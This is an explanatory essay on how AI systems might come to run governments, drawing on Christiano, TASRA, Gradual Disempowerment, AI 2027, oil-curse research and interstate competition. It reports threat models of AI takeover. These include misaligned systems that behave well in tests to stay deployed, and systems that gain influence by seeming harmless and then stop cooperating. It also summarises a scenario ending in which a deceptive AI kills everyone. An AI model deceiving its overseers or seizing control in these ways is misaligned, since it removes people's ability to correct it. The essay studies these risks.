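# Scenarios of AI-run states: how they are supposed to come about, how fast, and what would show it

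## What an AI-run state means and who has described one

An AI-run state is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or effectively determine most administrative and policy decisions, regardless of who formally signs them. No country fits that description today. The idea comes from a small body of writing on the risks of advanced AI, most of it from 2019 or later. It describes governments that still hold elections and swear in ministers while software takes over advising, drafting, deciding and eventually enforcing. Some of these writers expect the change to come through a long series of individually sensible purchases of AI systems, while others describe it happening within months, around 2027.

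The words "effectively determine" matter most in the definition. A minister who signs whatever a system gives her has a legal power she does not exercise. In principle, one could test for this by removing the human signature and counting how many decisions change. If hardly any do, the AI was already determining them. "Most" is harder to define. A government makes millions of decisions about parking fines and tax codes but only a handful about budgets and wars, so a simple count would classify a state as AI-run once it had automated the routine decisions. The AI must also determine important decisions, and how much each should count is a matter of judgement.

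### Four degrees of delegation

A homeowner who wants to add a second storey may apply to her town for permission through a website, and a program may reject her form at once if she leaves a field empty or enters a height above nine metres. This kind of automation has little to do with an AI-run state, because people wrote the nine-metre rule, anyone can look it up, and an official or a judge can point to the exact reason the application failed.

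Handing the decision to AI begins where the case calls for judgement and a system supplies it. Does the new storey put too much of the neighbour's garden in shadow? Does it suit the street? Modern AI systems learn to answer such questions from examples, and nobody can simply read the reason for an answer off a list of rules. How much of the decision the town hands over is the degree of delegation, and there are four:

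1. The AI advises. The planning officer reads the file, asks a chatbot whether the shadow is likely to breach the town's policy, weighs the answer against her own view and writes the decision.
2. The AI drafts. The system reads the file and writes a full decision with reasons and conditions. The officer edits it, or throws it away and starts again.
3. The AI decides subject to human approval. The system reaches a verdict on every application in the week's pile, and the officer clicks to approve or stop each one.
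4. The AI decides and acts alone. The system issues the permit, bills the homeowner and books the inspection. No officer sees the case unless somebody complains.

The homeowner gets the same letter each time, but the effort it takes the officer to disagree varies. An officer who is writing the decision herself can ignore the chatbot with no extra work. To reject a draft, she has to write the decision herself, and to stop a verdict in the weekly pile, she has to open a file she hasn't read. An officer who never stops anything has, by the definition above, handed over the decision, whatever her title under the town's rules. The same four degrees apply to a tax assessment, a clause in a bill or an order to fire a missile.

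A system that acts alone is usually an AI agent, which carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal rather than only answering questions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. The difference can arise without anyone wanting it. For example, if a town trains its permit system to keep complaints down, the system may learn to approve nearly everything, because refused applicants complain and neighbours often find out too late to object. The more frightening kind of misaligned AI hides the difference and behaves well in tests because good behaviour keeps it in use.

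### Who has described one

The earliest of the main texts is Paul Christiano's blog post *What failure looks like* (2019), which he meant to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that seizes power by surprise. In the first part of his story, AI makes institutions better and better at whatever they can measure, so police forces reduce complaints instead of crime and legislators pass laws that only seem to address real problems. In the second part, some AI systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless, then stop cooperating when a shock arrives. He also allows for a version with no visible catastrophe, in which leaders may find that they are in control only in name as police forces, bureaucracies and armies automate.

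*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the harms that AI could do to whole societies into six types, according to who is accountable for the technology and whether they expected or intended the harm. Its most relevant example here is a short story, "The Corrupt Mediator", in which neighbouring governments start using software to negotiate laws and treaties with each other. The software learns to maximise its own use, so it keeps settling small disputes, which relieves the staff involved, while making the agreements between governments more and more complicated. Eventually the governments cannot conduct foreign affairs without it. Trade declines, wars become more frequent, and no single country can negotiate its way out.

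Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the slow version and gave its fullest statement in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any AI planning it. Their case about the state rests on the premise that governments look after their citizens partly because they need the citizens' taxes, labour and cooperation. A profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, presents the argument as a sequence of events. In its scenario, politicians first use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy, which works, so their rivals do the same. Officials discover only later that they do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them.

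AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario with dates. In it, a fictional American company automates AI research in 2027, and the US government deploys the resulting systems throughout its military and among its policymakers. The scenario has two endings. In one, the AI is misaligned, and it deceives and kills everyone. In the other, the company's AI is loyal to a small committee of executives and officials, which gives them power over everyone else.

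Finally, *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers five scenarios with two endings each to help policymakers test their plans. The scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up and in whether one actor or many control the results. Most of the ten endings contain nothing like an AI-run state. In one of them, set in late 2028, companies hand whole projects to AI agents while most governments remain slow to adopt them. In another, the American and Chinese militaries have largely automated their command structures by mid-2028, and retaliatory strikes launch within seconds. Only one ending, set in 2032 after AI systems have spent years improving themselves, includes "machine-led governance".

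Kulveit and colleagues trace the slow version of the scenario to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who listed the gradual erosion of human potential or core values among the disasters that could befall humanity.

Two questions separate these accounts. Does control pass slowly or within months? And must the AI be misaligned for it to happen?

| Account | How control passes | Must the AI be misaligned? | Dates |
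|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first part | Slowly | Yes, in the innocent way: it pursues what people can measure | None |
| Christiano, second part | Slowly, then in a sudden breakdown | Yes: it seeks influence | None |
| Critch and Russell, "The Corrupt Mediator" | Slowly | Yes, in the innocent way: it pursues its own use | None |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Slowly | No | None |
| AI 2027, ending with human extinction | Within months | Yes, and it deceives people | Year by year |
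| AI 2027, ending with committee rule | Within months | No: it serves the committee | Year by year |
| CFG, self-improving AI | Within a few years | Only in the ending called "Loss of control" | 2025 to 2032 |

In his replies to comments on the post, Christiano conceded that the slow phase could look pretty brief to an onlooker, because he expected dangerous systems to arrive only shortly before an explosion of technological change. The gap between things going wrong and an outright AI takeover might be about a year, which is not much slower than in AI 2027. The main difference is that the slow accounts contain no moment at which anyone seizes power, and so no obvious moment to resist. Christiano also wrote there that his median expectation was for people to solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he was describing what failure would look like if it came, not predicting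 it.

The boldest entry in the table is the "No" beside Kulveit and colleagues, who hold that institutions can drift away from human interests even if every AI system inside them follows its instructions exactly. They also call a state aligned or misaligned, depending on how far it gives people what they want, and a misaligned state could consist entirely of obedient software. If they are right, an AI company could not prevent this drift just by making its own systems perfectly faithful.

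Carl Shulman raised a good objection to this before their paper appeared. Commenting on Christiano's post in 2019, he thought that such halfway situations would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it at once to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo the damage would soon lose everything else. 80,000 Hours lists a similar argument among the reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing: if humanity avoids the other dangers of AI, advanced AI will help it through this one. Kulveit and colleagues answer that whoever holds back will lose out to competitors, so a government that keeps people in charge of its defence and economy will fall behind one that does not. This explains fairly well why a single government might not stop, but less well why a group of governments, each with superb advice, could not see the trap and agree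 to stay out of it. The "No" depends entirely on that point, and nobody has evidence that settles it.

Only AI 2027 and CFG give dates. In AI 2027, AI far surpasses human ability by the end of 2027. CFG's scenarios run from mid-2025 to 2029 or 2032, but CFG chose them partly to provoke thought, so a missed date counts for less than it would in a forecast. Christiano's post and the stories in TASRA give no dates ("The Production Web", a companion story about companies that automate themselves, opens with the word "Someday").

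*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, gives no timetable for AI taking over the state. The closest it comes is a quotation from Andrew Critch, one of TASRA's two authors, who in 2024 put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding the Earth to AGI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040. But this is Critch's personal estimate, and it concerns the automation of industry.

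### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Shulman also imagined a patchwork world in which AI has taken over the United States and China, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control. All three countries would be thoroughly automated. Japan could be an AI-run state in the full sense, with software deciding nearly everything, and its citizens might still be able to change course whenever they liked. A state can therefore be run by AI without its people losing control of it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of losing control: relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in what happens, and absolute disempowerment, in which institutions no longer serve people at all.

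In their picture of relative disempowerment, the state appears well governed. Crime and petty corruption fall, tax revenue rises, and public services improve. People still vote. But politicians consult AI systems on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, and AI systems do much of the work of implementing new laws. Citizens who object to a decision have trouble following the reasoning behind it, and an oversight board needs yet more AI to check it. Protest loses its force because the state can predict unrest and no longer needs the protesters' cooperation. Much of this requires AI only to advise and draft, so a country could go a long way in this direction while humans still formally approve every decision.

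Absolute disempowerment could come about in several ways. The state might pursue its own survival and power, and treat its people as a nuisance to manage. AI systems might write and interpret the law in a form that suits machines, until citizens need an AI to explain the rules they live under. Or the state might come to treat human judgement as a source of error, delay or security risk, and exclude it, either by open policy or through systems that quietly bypass it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the end result as a new kind of totalitarianism, highly capable by some measures, under which people struggle for basic autonomy and dignity.

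That would be easy to recognise without a definition. Relative disempowerment is harder to recognise, and a sceptic can fairly say that half the description already fits democracies. Few voters can read a tax code, ministers rely on their officials, and lobbyists draft bills. Christiano concedes something similar when he writes that, over the short term, the forces that take control away from people will not look very different from corporate lobbying. The difference has to lie in whether people can reverse course. Today, voters can remove a government, and the next one can give its officials new orders. Relative disempowerment begins when those new orders no longer have any effect.

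Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, how complex legislation has become, how large a part AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. The last of these is closest to what worries them and is also by far the hardest to measure.

Relative disempowerment might not be a disaster. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems manage expertly. Kulveit and colleagues disagree, at least about the economy. They think people who live no worse than today but can no longer direct resources to their own ends would have suffered an enormous loss. That judgement depends on how much control is worth for its own sake, which studies of government software can't settle.

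## Whether a state that needs its people less will serve them less

Whether people would lose that control in the first place is easier to study, because some governments already rely largely on money that their citizens did not earn. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about the state on how much it depends on its people, and oil exporters are the closest thing to a test of that argument.

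Governments need people to pay taxes, to do the work of the economy and the administration, and to fight. This need has given them self-interested reasons to look after people. A country that competes on skill has to run schools, and a country with a mass army does better if its soldiers feel the country is theirs. AI could supply the revenue, the work and eventually the force. The argument is that those reasons would then weaken, and so would responsiveness, the extent to which a government does what its citizens want, even if elections continued.

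Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly for their history. He argued that rulers' dependence on their subjects for soldiers and taxes did much to make states more inclusive. Kulveit and colleagues also say that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that democracy followed about two generations later. They suspect that a state's dependence on its people may do more than elections to constrain its government. This is hard to check because every state so far has depended on its people.

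The argument also doesn't fit all of history. Medieval lords depended on peasants for nearly everything but gave them almost no say, so being needed can't be enough to give people a say. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) responds by drawing on the historian Ian Morris, who observed that almost all farming societies were rigid hierarchies, and that only industry made it worthwhile for a state to have educated workers, prosperous consumers and scientists with some freedom. Presumably force can get a harvest out of a peasant but not the best ideas out of an engineer. If so, replacing skilled workers matters more for politics than replacing manual ones.

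Drago and Laine argue more bluntly that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power, by voting or by revolt. Once AI brings in the money, the first reason no longer applies. They name the result after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A state that lives on income from such resources, and so depends less on taxing its citizens, is called a rentier state.

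Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Even a selfish ruler has some reason to prepare his people for other work if the oil will run out, and until then he needs people to guard the wells and keep the accounts. AI does not run out, and it could do the guarding and the accounting too. Drago and Laine accept that parents may well always want human teachers for their children, but argue that the government will have lost its financial reason to pay for the school.

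### A government with a new source of money

Suppose a government raises 100 billion crowns a year, 80 billion from taxes on wages and 20 billion from taxes on company profits. Years later, AI does most of the work, and the government raises 20 billion from wages and 80 billion from profits, mostly those of AI companies. Total revenue and the electorate are unchanged.

| Event (all figures invented) | Revenue effect when wages supply 80% | Revenue effect when wages supply 20% |
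|---|---|---|
| A training programme raises all wages by 5% | Gain of 4 billion | Gain of 1 billion |
| One worker in ten loses a typical job | Loss of 8 billion | Loss of 2 billion |
| A quarter of wage earners refuse to pay tax | Loss of 20 billion | Loss of 5 billion |
| Companies move a quarter of their profits abroad | Loss of 5 billion | Loss of 20 billion |

If the training programme costs 3 billion a year, it pays for itself in the first period and loses 2 billion in the second. The finance minister, who used to defend it, now wants to close it. A tax strike would once have forced the government to negotiate within weeks, but now it is only a nuisance. The people the minister has to listen to are now those who run the AI companies.

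But each citizen still has one vote, a party that closes a popular programme loses as many votes as before, and the courts have the same powers. If the police and the army are still human, a crowd in the main square is also as hard to clear as it was. Financial pressure on the government supported voters' demands in the first period but works against them in the second, so the outcome depends on whether voters are strong enough by themselves.

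Kulveit and colleagues point to a further change that revenue figures don't capture. People whose jobs have gone need an income, and the obvious source is the state. They lose the leverage they had when the government needed their money, and the government gains leverage over them because they now depend on its payments.

How likely is a swing as large as this? Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of the whole economy:

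(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that measures roughly how far taxable work shrinks when the government taxes it. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, so α is about 0.4. Assuming for illustration that ε is 1, the ceiling is 0.6 divided by 1.6, or 37.5% of the economy. If the workers' share fell to 10%, the ceiling would fall to about 9%, and no tax reform could keep wages a central source of government revenue.

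Irwin and colleagues would fill the gap with a token tax, a surcharge on each sale of an AI model's output to a final customer (tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill their services). They want governments to pass the tax soon, while governments still have a reason to care. The tax might well keep the government funded, but it would do much less to restore the government's dependence on its people. A government that lives on token taxes needs people only as customers, and it hardly needs them at all if it supplies the money they spend.

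### What oil has done to governments

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil money makes governments less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the claim statistically, which earlier work, mostly case studies from the Middle East, had not done. He scored the governments of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 from 0 to 10 on how democratic they were. He then tested whether countries with large oil exports relative to their economies scored lower five years later, after allowing for income, the size of the Muslim population, OECD membership and the country's earlier democracy score.

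A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports came to about 45% of the economy, scored about 1.5 points lower on the scale because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm products did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them rather than straight to the government.

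The damage was much worse in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect of finding an oil field worth $10 billion a year in a country of twenty million people with no oil exports. The country would lose 0.93 points over five years if its income was $800 a head, but 0.16 if it was $8,000. He noted that large discoveries seemed to have done no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

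Ross also tried to find out why oil had this effect, and these results support Kulveit and colleagues less than his main finding does. If untaxed citizens demand less of their governments, controlling for taxes should remove much of the oil effect, but it removed only 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross looked two or three years after a change in taxes instead of one, and he concluded that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all. Government spending, which he used as a sign of patronage, accounted for about 7% of the oil effect, and military spending for about 6%.

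Ross's numbers also don't apply to a state that taxes AI companies, a problem that neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Drago and Laine discuss. His measure of taxation includes taxes on company profits, so by that measure the invented country above has not become a rentier state. It gets 100% of its revenue from taxes both before and after. The standard definition, by the economist Hazem Beblawi, doesn't fit the country well either. In a rentier state, the money comes from foreigners and goes directly to the government, and only a few people help produce it. An AI company has few employees, but much of its money may come from customers at home, and the company receives it before the government does. The analogy with rentier states may still hold, since having few employees is arguably the part that matters.

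The most serious challenge to the idea came from Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo in 2011. Comparing Kuwait with Denmark can mislead, because the two differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo used records going back to 1800 and controlled for permanent differences between countries, in effect testing whether a country became less democratic as its oil wealth grew. They found no such effect. Ten years earlier, Ross had reported in a footnote to his paper that when he ran this kind of test, oil was no longer statistically significant, and neither was almost anything else in the model.

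Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The big oil change*. They conceded that there may have been no oil curse before the 1970s but found a pronounced one from about 1980. In the 1970s, governments of developing countries took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. Rulers could not use money they never received to stay in power, so Andersen and Ross fault Haber and Menaldo for assuming that the relationship between oil and democracy stayed the same for two hundred years.

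Ross was defending his own theory, but Lall wrote neither paper and also found support for it. Historical records have many gaps, and researchers often drop the incomplete cases. Lall instead filled the gaps with several plausible estimates, a method called multiple imputation, and the data supported Andersen and Ross, again only for the period after governments seized the oil income. So the evidence for a curse is decent, but limited to that period.

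The argument applies best to the few countries where AI profits are both made and kept. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies are good at recording their profits in places with low taxes. A country that uses AI everywhere but hosts none of the companies might lose its wage taxes and gain very little in return. Its government would be poor, which is bad for its citizens in other ways, but it would not be independent of them as a rentier state is.

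*The Political Resource Curse* (2014), which covers 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, provides the finding that bears most directly on AI-run states. It separates two effects that other studies had combined, and finds that resource money stops autocracies from becoming democracies, over both the short and the long term, but has no appreciable effect on whether democracies fall. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti with a compatible result, in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

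This fits Tilly's history better than it fits Kulveit and colleagues' use of that history. Tilly explained how people *won* a say in government, in part by bargaining with kings who wanted money for wars. It does not follow that people lose their say once the king has money of his own. Taxation also does not always lead to people gaining a say. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had produced revolts but had not turned into pressure for democracy.

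Norway is the usual exception. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and it remains one of the best-governed countries in the world. Drago and Laine explain this by its starting point: it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and an active press, long before it found oil. That is probably right, but Norway is a weak exception because, by their figures, oil supplies only about 30% of the government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Much of the rest must come from working Norwegians. Norway is therefore evidence that a good government can stay good after a windfall, but not that it would stay good if it stopped needing taxpayers. Botswana may be harder for the theory to explain. It has held regular elections since 1966, and it comes first in Ross's list of countries that rely on non-fuel minerals, with mineral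 exports worth 35% of its economy.

Similar resource income has produced very different results in different autocracies. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, then had one ruler for decades, and later received a little over $8,000 per person a year from their resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is very hard to reconcile with these figures in Oman's case.

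Oman's sultan built clinics for his people even though he didn't need their taxes. Eibl and Hertog argue that he acted out of fear, because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt tend to buy people off with a welfare state. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who provides benefits under threat can withdraw them, and that a government with advanced AI would see most revolts coming and could use cheap armed drones against the rest. This is plausible, and it makes the argument depend more on force than on money. An autocrat with advanced AI is more dangerous than one with oil mainly because he may not need soldiers, who could refuse to shoot.

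So the oil record tests only one part of the dependence argument. Even the richest oil state needs human officials, human police and at least some human workers, and this may give it more reason to serve its citizens than their taxes do. If so, the oil record understates the effect AI would have. Kulveit and colleagues can reasonably argue this, but the more AI differs from oil, the less the experience of oil states supports their case.

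### Pensioners, voters and loyal advisers

Pensioners are a large group in most democracies. They do little paid work, do not serve in the army and cost the state a great deal, yet the state serves them fairly well. If it served people according to their economic usefulness, pensions would be easy to cut. But politicians who propose cutting them usually regret it, and pensions are among the largest items in most budgets because old people vote.

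A defender of the dependence argument can say that pensioners benefit from living among workers, who expect to grow old, love their parents, and have the leverage that pensioners lack. In a country where AI does the work, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position, without workers to rely on. This is a fair reply, so the example of pensioners can't settle the matter. But pensions do count against Drago and Laine's prediction that, if nothing changes, people without economic value will at best live on the charity of the powerful, because a pension that voters defend at every election is not charity. Votes are part of the second reason on Drago and Laine's own list, and losing the first reason does not remove the second.

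They also argue that competition between countries will make governments stingy, because a government that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income will fall behind one that lets the companies reinvest the money. How much this matters depends on how rich AI makes everybody. If AI multiplied the economy by ten, a government could keep everybody at present standards for a tenth of the new national income, which is not obviously a fatal handicap. That share would be larger if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, which people need to live, and Kulveit and colleagues fear they might.

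The legal right to vote does not depend on the market value of a person's labour, so people whose labour became worthless would keep it unless somebody took it away or made it pointless. Kulveit and colleagues have both possibilities in mind. They think that elections could continue while the decisions that matter move out of voters' reach, and that a government which wanted to roll back civil liberties could do so at a lower economic cost. The second claim seems right, since a general strike against a stolen election in the invented country would cost the treasury far less than it used to. But this matters only if there are politicians who would already like to be free of their voters and whom the economic cost has so far held back. Such politicians surely exist, but nobody has measured how many there are in a country like Norway, or how much of their restraint comes from economics instead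 of from courts, habit or their own party.

The hardest objection to answer is that citizens might have powerful AI too, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that only the government does. Each citizen might have an AI adviser as capable as the government's and loyal to her alone. On the morning the budget comes out, it could tell her that school funding has fallen for the third year running. It could also explain a 900-page bill, show her who gains from a particular clause, and find the 40,000 other people in her region who would object if they knew. Gradual loss of control is dangerous largely because people don't notice it or can't organise against it in time, and such an adviser would be good at helping them do both. 80,000 Hours, which lists a short form of this objection, says that it feels very uncertain how likely these scenarios are.

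The writers who worry most about disempowerment partly agree. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that represent people's interests while remaining competitive, and Drago and Laine want AI that answers directly to individual users. Under both proposals, people still have to build loyal advisers. A company that sells advice to millions of citizens may have its own views on the legislation they ask about, or a large contract with the government. The government's systems may also be better, since it can pay for more of them.

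Even if the advisers are excellent, they can tell people that they are losing power but can't give them any. That hardly matters where elections are honest, because a well-informed majority that can coordinate can already vote the government out, and it would probably be a stronger electorate than any that exists now. Where the ruler controls the vote count, an adviser can explain a citizen's position to her fully but can do very little to improve it. Between these two cases, much depends on timing. The advisers are most useful while people can still strike, withhold taxes or vote a government out, so they need to arrive before the state has replaced its workers, or at least at about the same time.

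## What pushes governments to delegate and what holds them back

How soon a state replaces its workers depends on what its leaders would gain and on who can stop them. Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives: competition with other governments, cheaper and faster administration, and rulers' desire for obedient officials. These incentives apply to different parts of the state. Rivalry with a neighbour, for example, gives a government reason to automate air defence but little reason to automate pet licensing.

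### Competition between states

A simple game shows how the fear of falling behind could trap two rival states, A and B. Each state decides whether to keep people in charge of its important decisions or delegate those decisions to AI. The numbers are invented and rate each outcome for each government from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
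| **A delegates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps people in charge, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 1 by keeping people in charge and 2 by delegating. A therefore does better by delegating in either case, and so does B. Both delegate and get 2 each, but they would have got 3 each if both had kept people in charge. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

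Delegating stops being a trap if AI is bad enough at the job. In the table, a state gains one point by delegating, whatever its rival does. If the AI's mistakes also lost its own side two points, both states would keep people in charge without any treaty. But such harm deters a government only if the government notices it and cares. A government would notice if its air defences shot down an airliner. It might not notice or mind its citizens slowly losing their say, and the table would then leave out that loss because it records only the governments' payoffs.

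The two states can also escape if they face the same choice every year and can see what the other is doing. Suppose each holds back until the other delegates, and then both delegate for good. A state that breaks the arrangement gains one point this year and loses one point in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the one-point gain when *d* is above 1/2. Most governments are probably that patient. But if the cheating stays hidden for *k* years, the condition becomes *d*<sup>*k*</sup> > 1/2, and with five years of secrecy *d* has to exceed about 0.87. Delegation is easy to hide, because satellites can't detect an AI adviser in a ministry. The arrangement would also fail if a head start could win the rivalry outright, because the other state could no longer retaliate.

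Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names three conditions that could each in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders. A world government could forbid delegation, and coordination works much like the yearly arrangement above. If defenders have such an advantage that B's automated army can't take anything from A, then A loses little by holding back and B gains little by delegating. If all three conditions are missing, Assadi finds it difficult to see how to avoid a future that almost nobody would have chosen.

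*Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes and colleagues in International Studies Quarterly (2024), treats competitive pressure and technology as influences on how states are structured internally ("anarchy" here means the absence of a world government). In an earlier example of this idea, *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994), Spruyt argued that the way sovereign territorial states organised themselves, including their standard weights and measures, made them richer and better at war than rival forms of political organisation.

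*Technological Change and the International System* covers two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states, which makes competition stronger. This supports Kulveit and colleagues only in part, because adopting a technology quickly, as some countries did with railways, does not mean letting it make decisions. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* comes closer to the question of who decides. It finds that competition can speed up centralisation, but only where states already have reasons to prefer direct rule. If delegation to AI works the same way, competition would speed it up in governments that already wanted to delegate and have much less effect on the rest.

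*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) describes governments racing to secure AI as a national asset while relying on a global market for data, computing and skilled people. A government that rents its AI from a rival's companies may have good reason to keep its own people in charge of its defences. Competition is therefore a strong reason to expect delegation in the armed forces of the few great powers that build their own AI, but a fairly weak one for most other offices in most other countries.

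### Cheaper and faster offices

Restaurant owners in New York wait about eighteen months for permission to put tables on the pavement. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, complained in an interview that eight of the nine steps are mostly paperwork, including three-dimensional drawings that owners keep getting wrong. His guest, Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, said that almost any public service, even a building permit, could be completed in a minute. Applicants would gain, and so would taxpayers if the savings reached them. Ilves also thinks rich countries are running out of staff, and that the main question is whether automation can keep up with retirements.

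Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) go further in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, arguing that once AGI exists, governing well would essentially require AI agents to take over most administrative tasks, because they would do them better, more cheaply and on a larger scale. This is partly true by definition, since they define AGI as AI that matches or beats people at all decision-making tasks. Still, their example from the US tax service suggests that better AI could also be fairer. The service's software automatically opens audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough to check with fixed rules, and the burden falls heavily on Black single mothers. More capable systems could be less likely to open audits over small discrepancies and could also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

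Governments do not always achieve the savings they expect from delegating work to AI. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tried a model for detecting fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that some of the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up, a problem that a better model would not have fixed.

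Where automation works, it may put pressure on the parts of government that are slow for a good reason. Restaurant owners in New York, for example, need approval from a community board, which represents the neighbourhood. Suppose paperwork takes fifteen of the eighteen months and the board takes three. If AI reduces the paperwork to a day, the board goes from a sixth of the wait to nearly all of it, and restaurant owners will direct their complaints at the board instead of the forms. The city can then accept some delay or cut back on consultation.

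### Officials who obey

Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if somebody successfully controls them, don't drag their feet, take bribes, build up a following or refuse orders on principle, as human officials can. Such a staff would most obviously benefit an autocrat, but it would also appeal to a newly elected minister who thinks her department is quietly burying her programme. Bullock and colleagues list a related possible benefit of AGI, which is that it could carry a legislature's wishes to government agencies more reliably than people do. They also warn that, without deliberate arrangements for spreading control, a very small number of people would end up making the decisions.

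The evidence for this incentive is mostly theoretical. Lane and Li, in *Economic Origins of Digital Dictatorship and Democracy*, build a model in which the information technology that lets monopolists extract more money from customers also lets states use force more efficiently. The model makes it plausible that rulers would want the technology, but it can't show how many would hand over decisions to get it.

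The incentive fails when the ruler does not control the system. Kruck argues that states struggle to control military innovation when the experts work for private companies, and that even the United States, the leading power in military AI, has struggled with this. A president who replaces ten thousand officials with one company's model may remove many small sources of resistance, but she then depends on a supplier that could refuse all her requests at once. The model may also be misaligned. Bullock and colleagues add that a model used by many agencies can repeat a harmful decision across all of them, and that punishment cannot deter it. For that reason, a cautious autocrat might well prefer human officials, whom he can threaten with punishment.

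### When citizens use AI first

A government that doesn't want to delegate work to AI may still have to, because its citizens already use AI to deal with it. Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student at the Centre for Digital Governance in Berlin, uses the term "agentic flooding" for the problem of people's AI agents sending public services more applications, requests and appeals than the staff can handle. Schneider says he filed one freedom-of-information request in seven years and then five in two weeks.

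Tom Loosemore, a consultant, writes in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that many services stay affordable because they are so slow and confusing that people who qualify give up. In effect, bad websites ration these services, which is unfair but convenient for the government. Loosemore asked an AI agent whether his house was in the right band for council tax, the British local property tax. It told him his band was higher than his neighbours' and offered to investigate further. He stopped it there, but estimates that a complete appeal would have taken one click and about 12 pence.

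At that price, a thousand appeals would cost the senders £120 in total. If an official took two hours to read and answer each one, answering them all would take more than a year of one person's work. The office can hire more staff, make applying harder, simplify the rules or let AI deal with the appeals. Ilves expects many governments to try to make applying harder, with more online tests to prove that the applicant is human and more appointments in person. He thinks this would be a tragic mistake because most of the demand reflects real needs. Loosemore expects governments to clarify and tighten their rules, which would remove useful grey areas. Letting AI handle the appeals is probably the cheapest response, and it moves the office toward having software read what other software wrote while an official approves the results in bulk.

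Loosemore says that British benefit appeals have risen by over 60% since the first AI tools for benefit claimants appeared in 2022. He gives this as an example of demand that "might be attributed" to AI, but offers no evidence that AI caused any of the rise. It is also unclear what he is counting, because he writes of appeals "to the Department", whereas British claimants appeal to an independent tribunal, usually after asking the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider.

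A rise may also have ordinary causes. Appeals had fallen sharply during the pandemic, so 2022 is a low starting point, and claims for disability benefits have grown a great deal since then. More claims lead to more refusals, and so to more appeals, even if nobody uses a chatbot. ChatGPT became available only at the end of November 2022. A fair test would track the share of refused claimants who appeal, and compare benefits for which AI tools exist with those for which they don't. Until somebody does this, the 60% figure is not evidence of agentic flooding, although the mechanism is plausible and will become more so as agents improve.

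### Laws, courts, unions and blame

European law restricts delegation most directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government could try to get round this by having an official click "approve". The European Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That test is similar to the idea of AI that "effectively determines" a decision.

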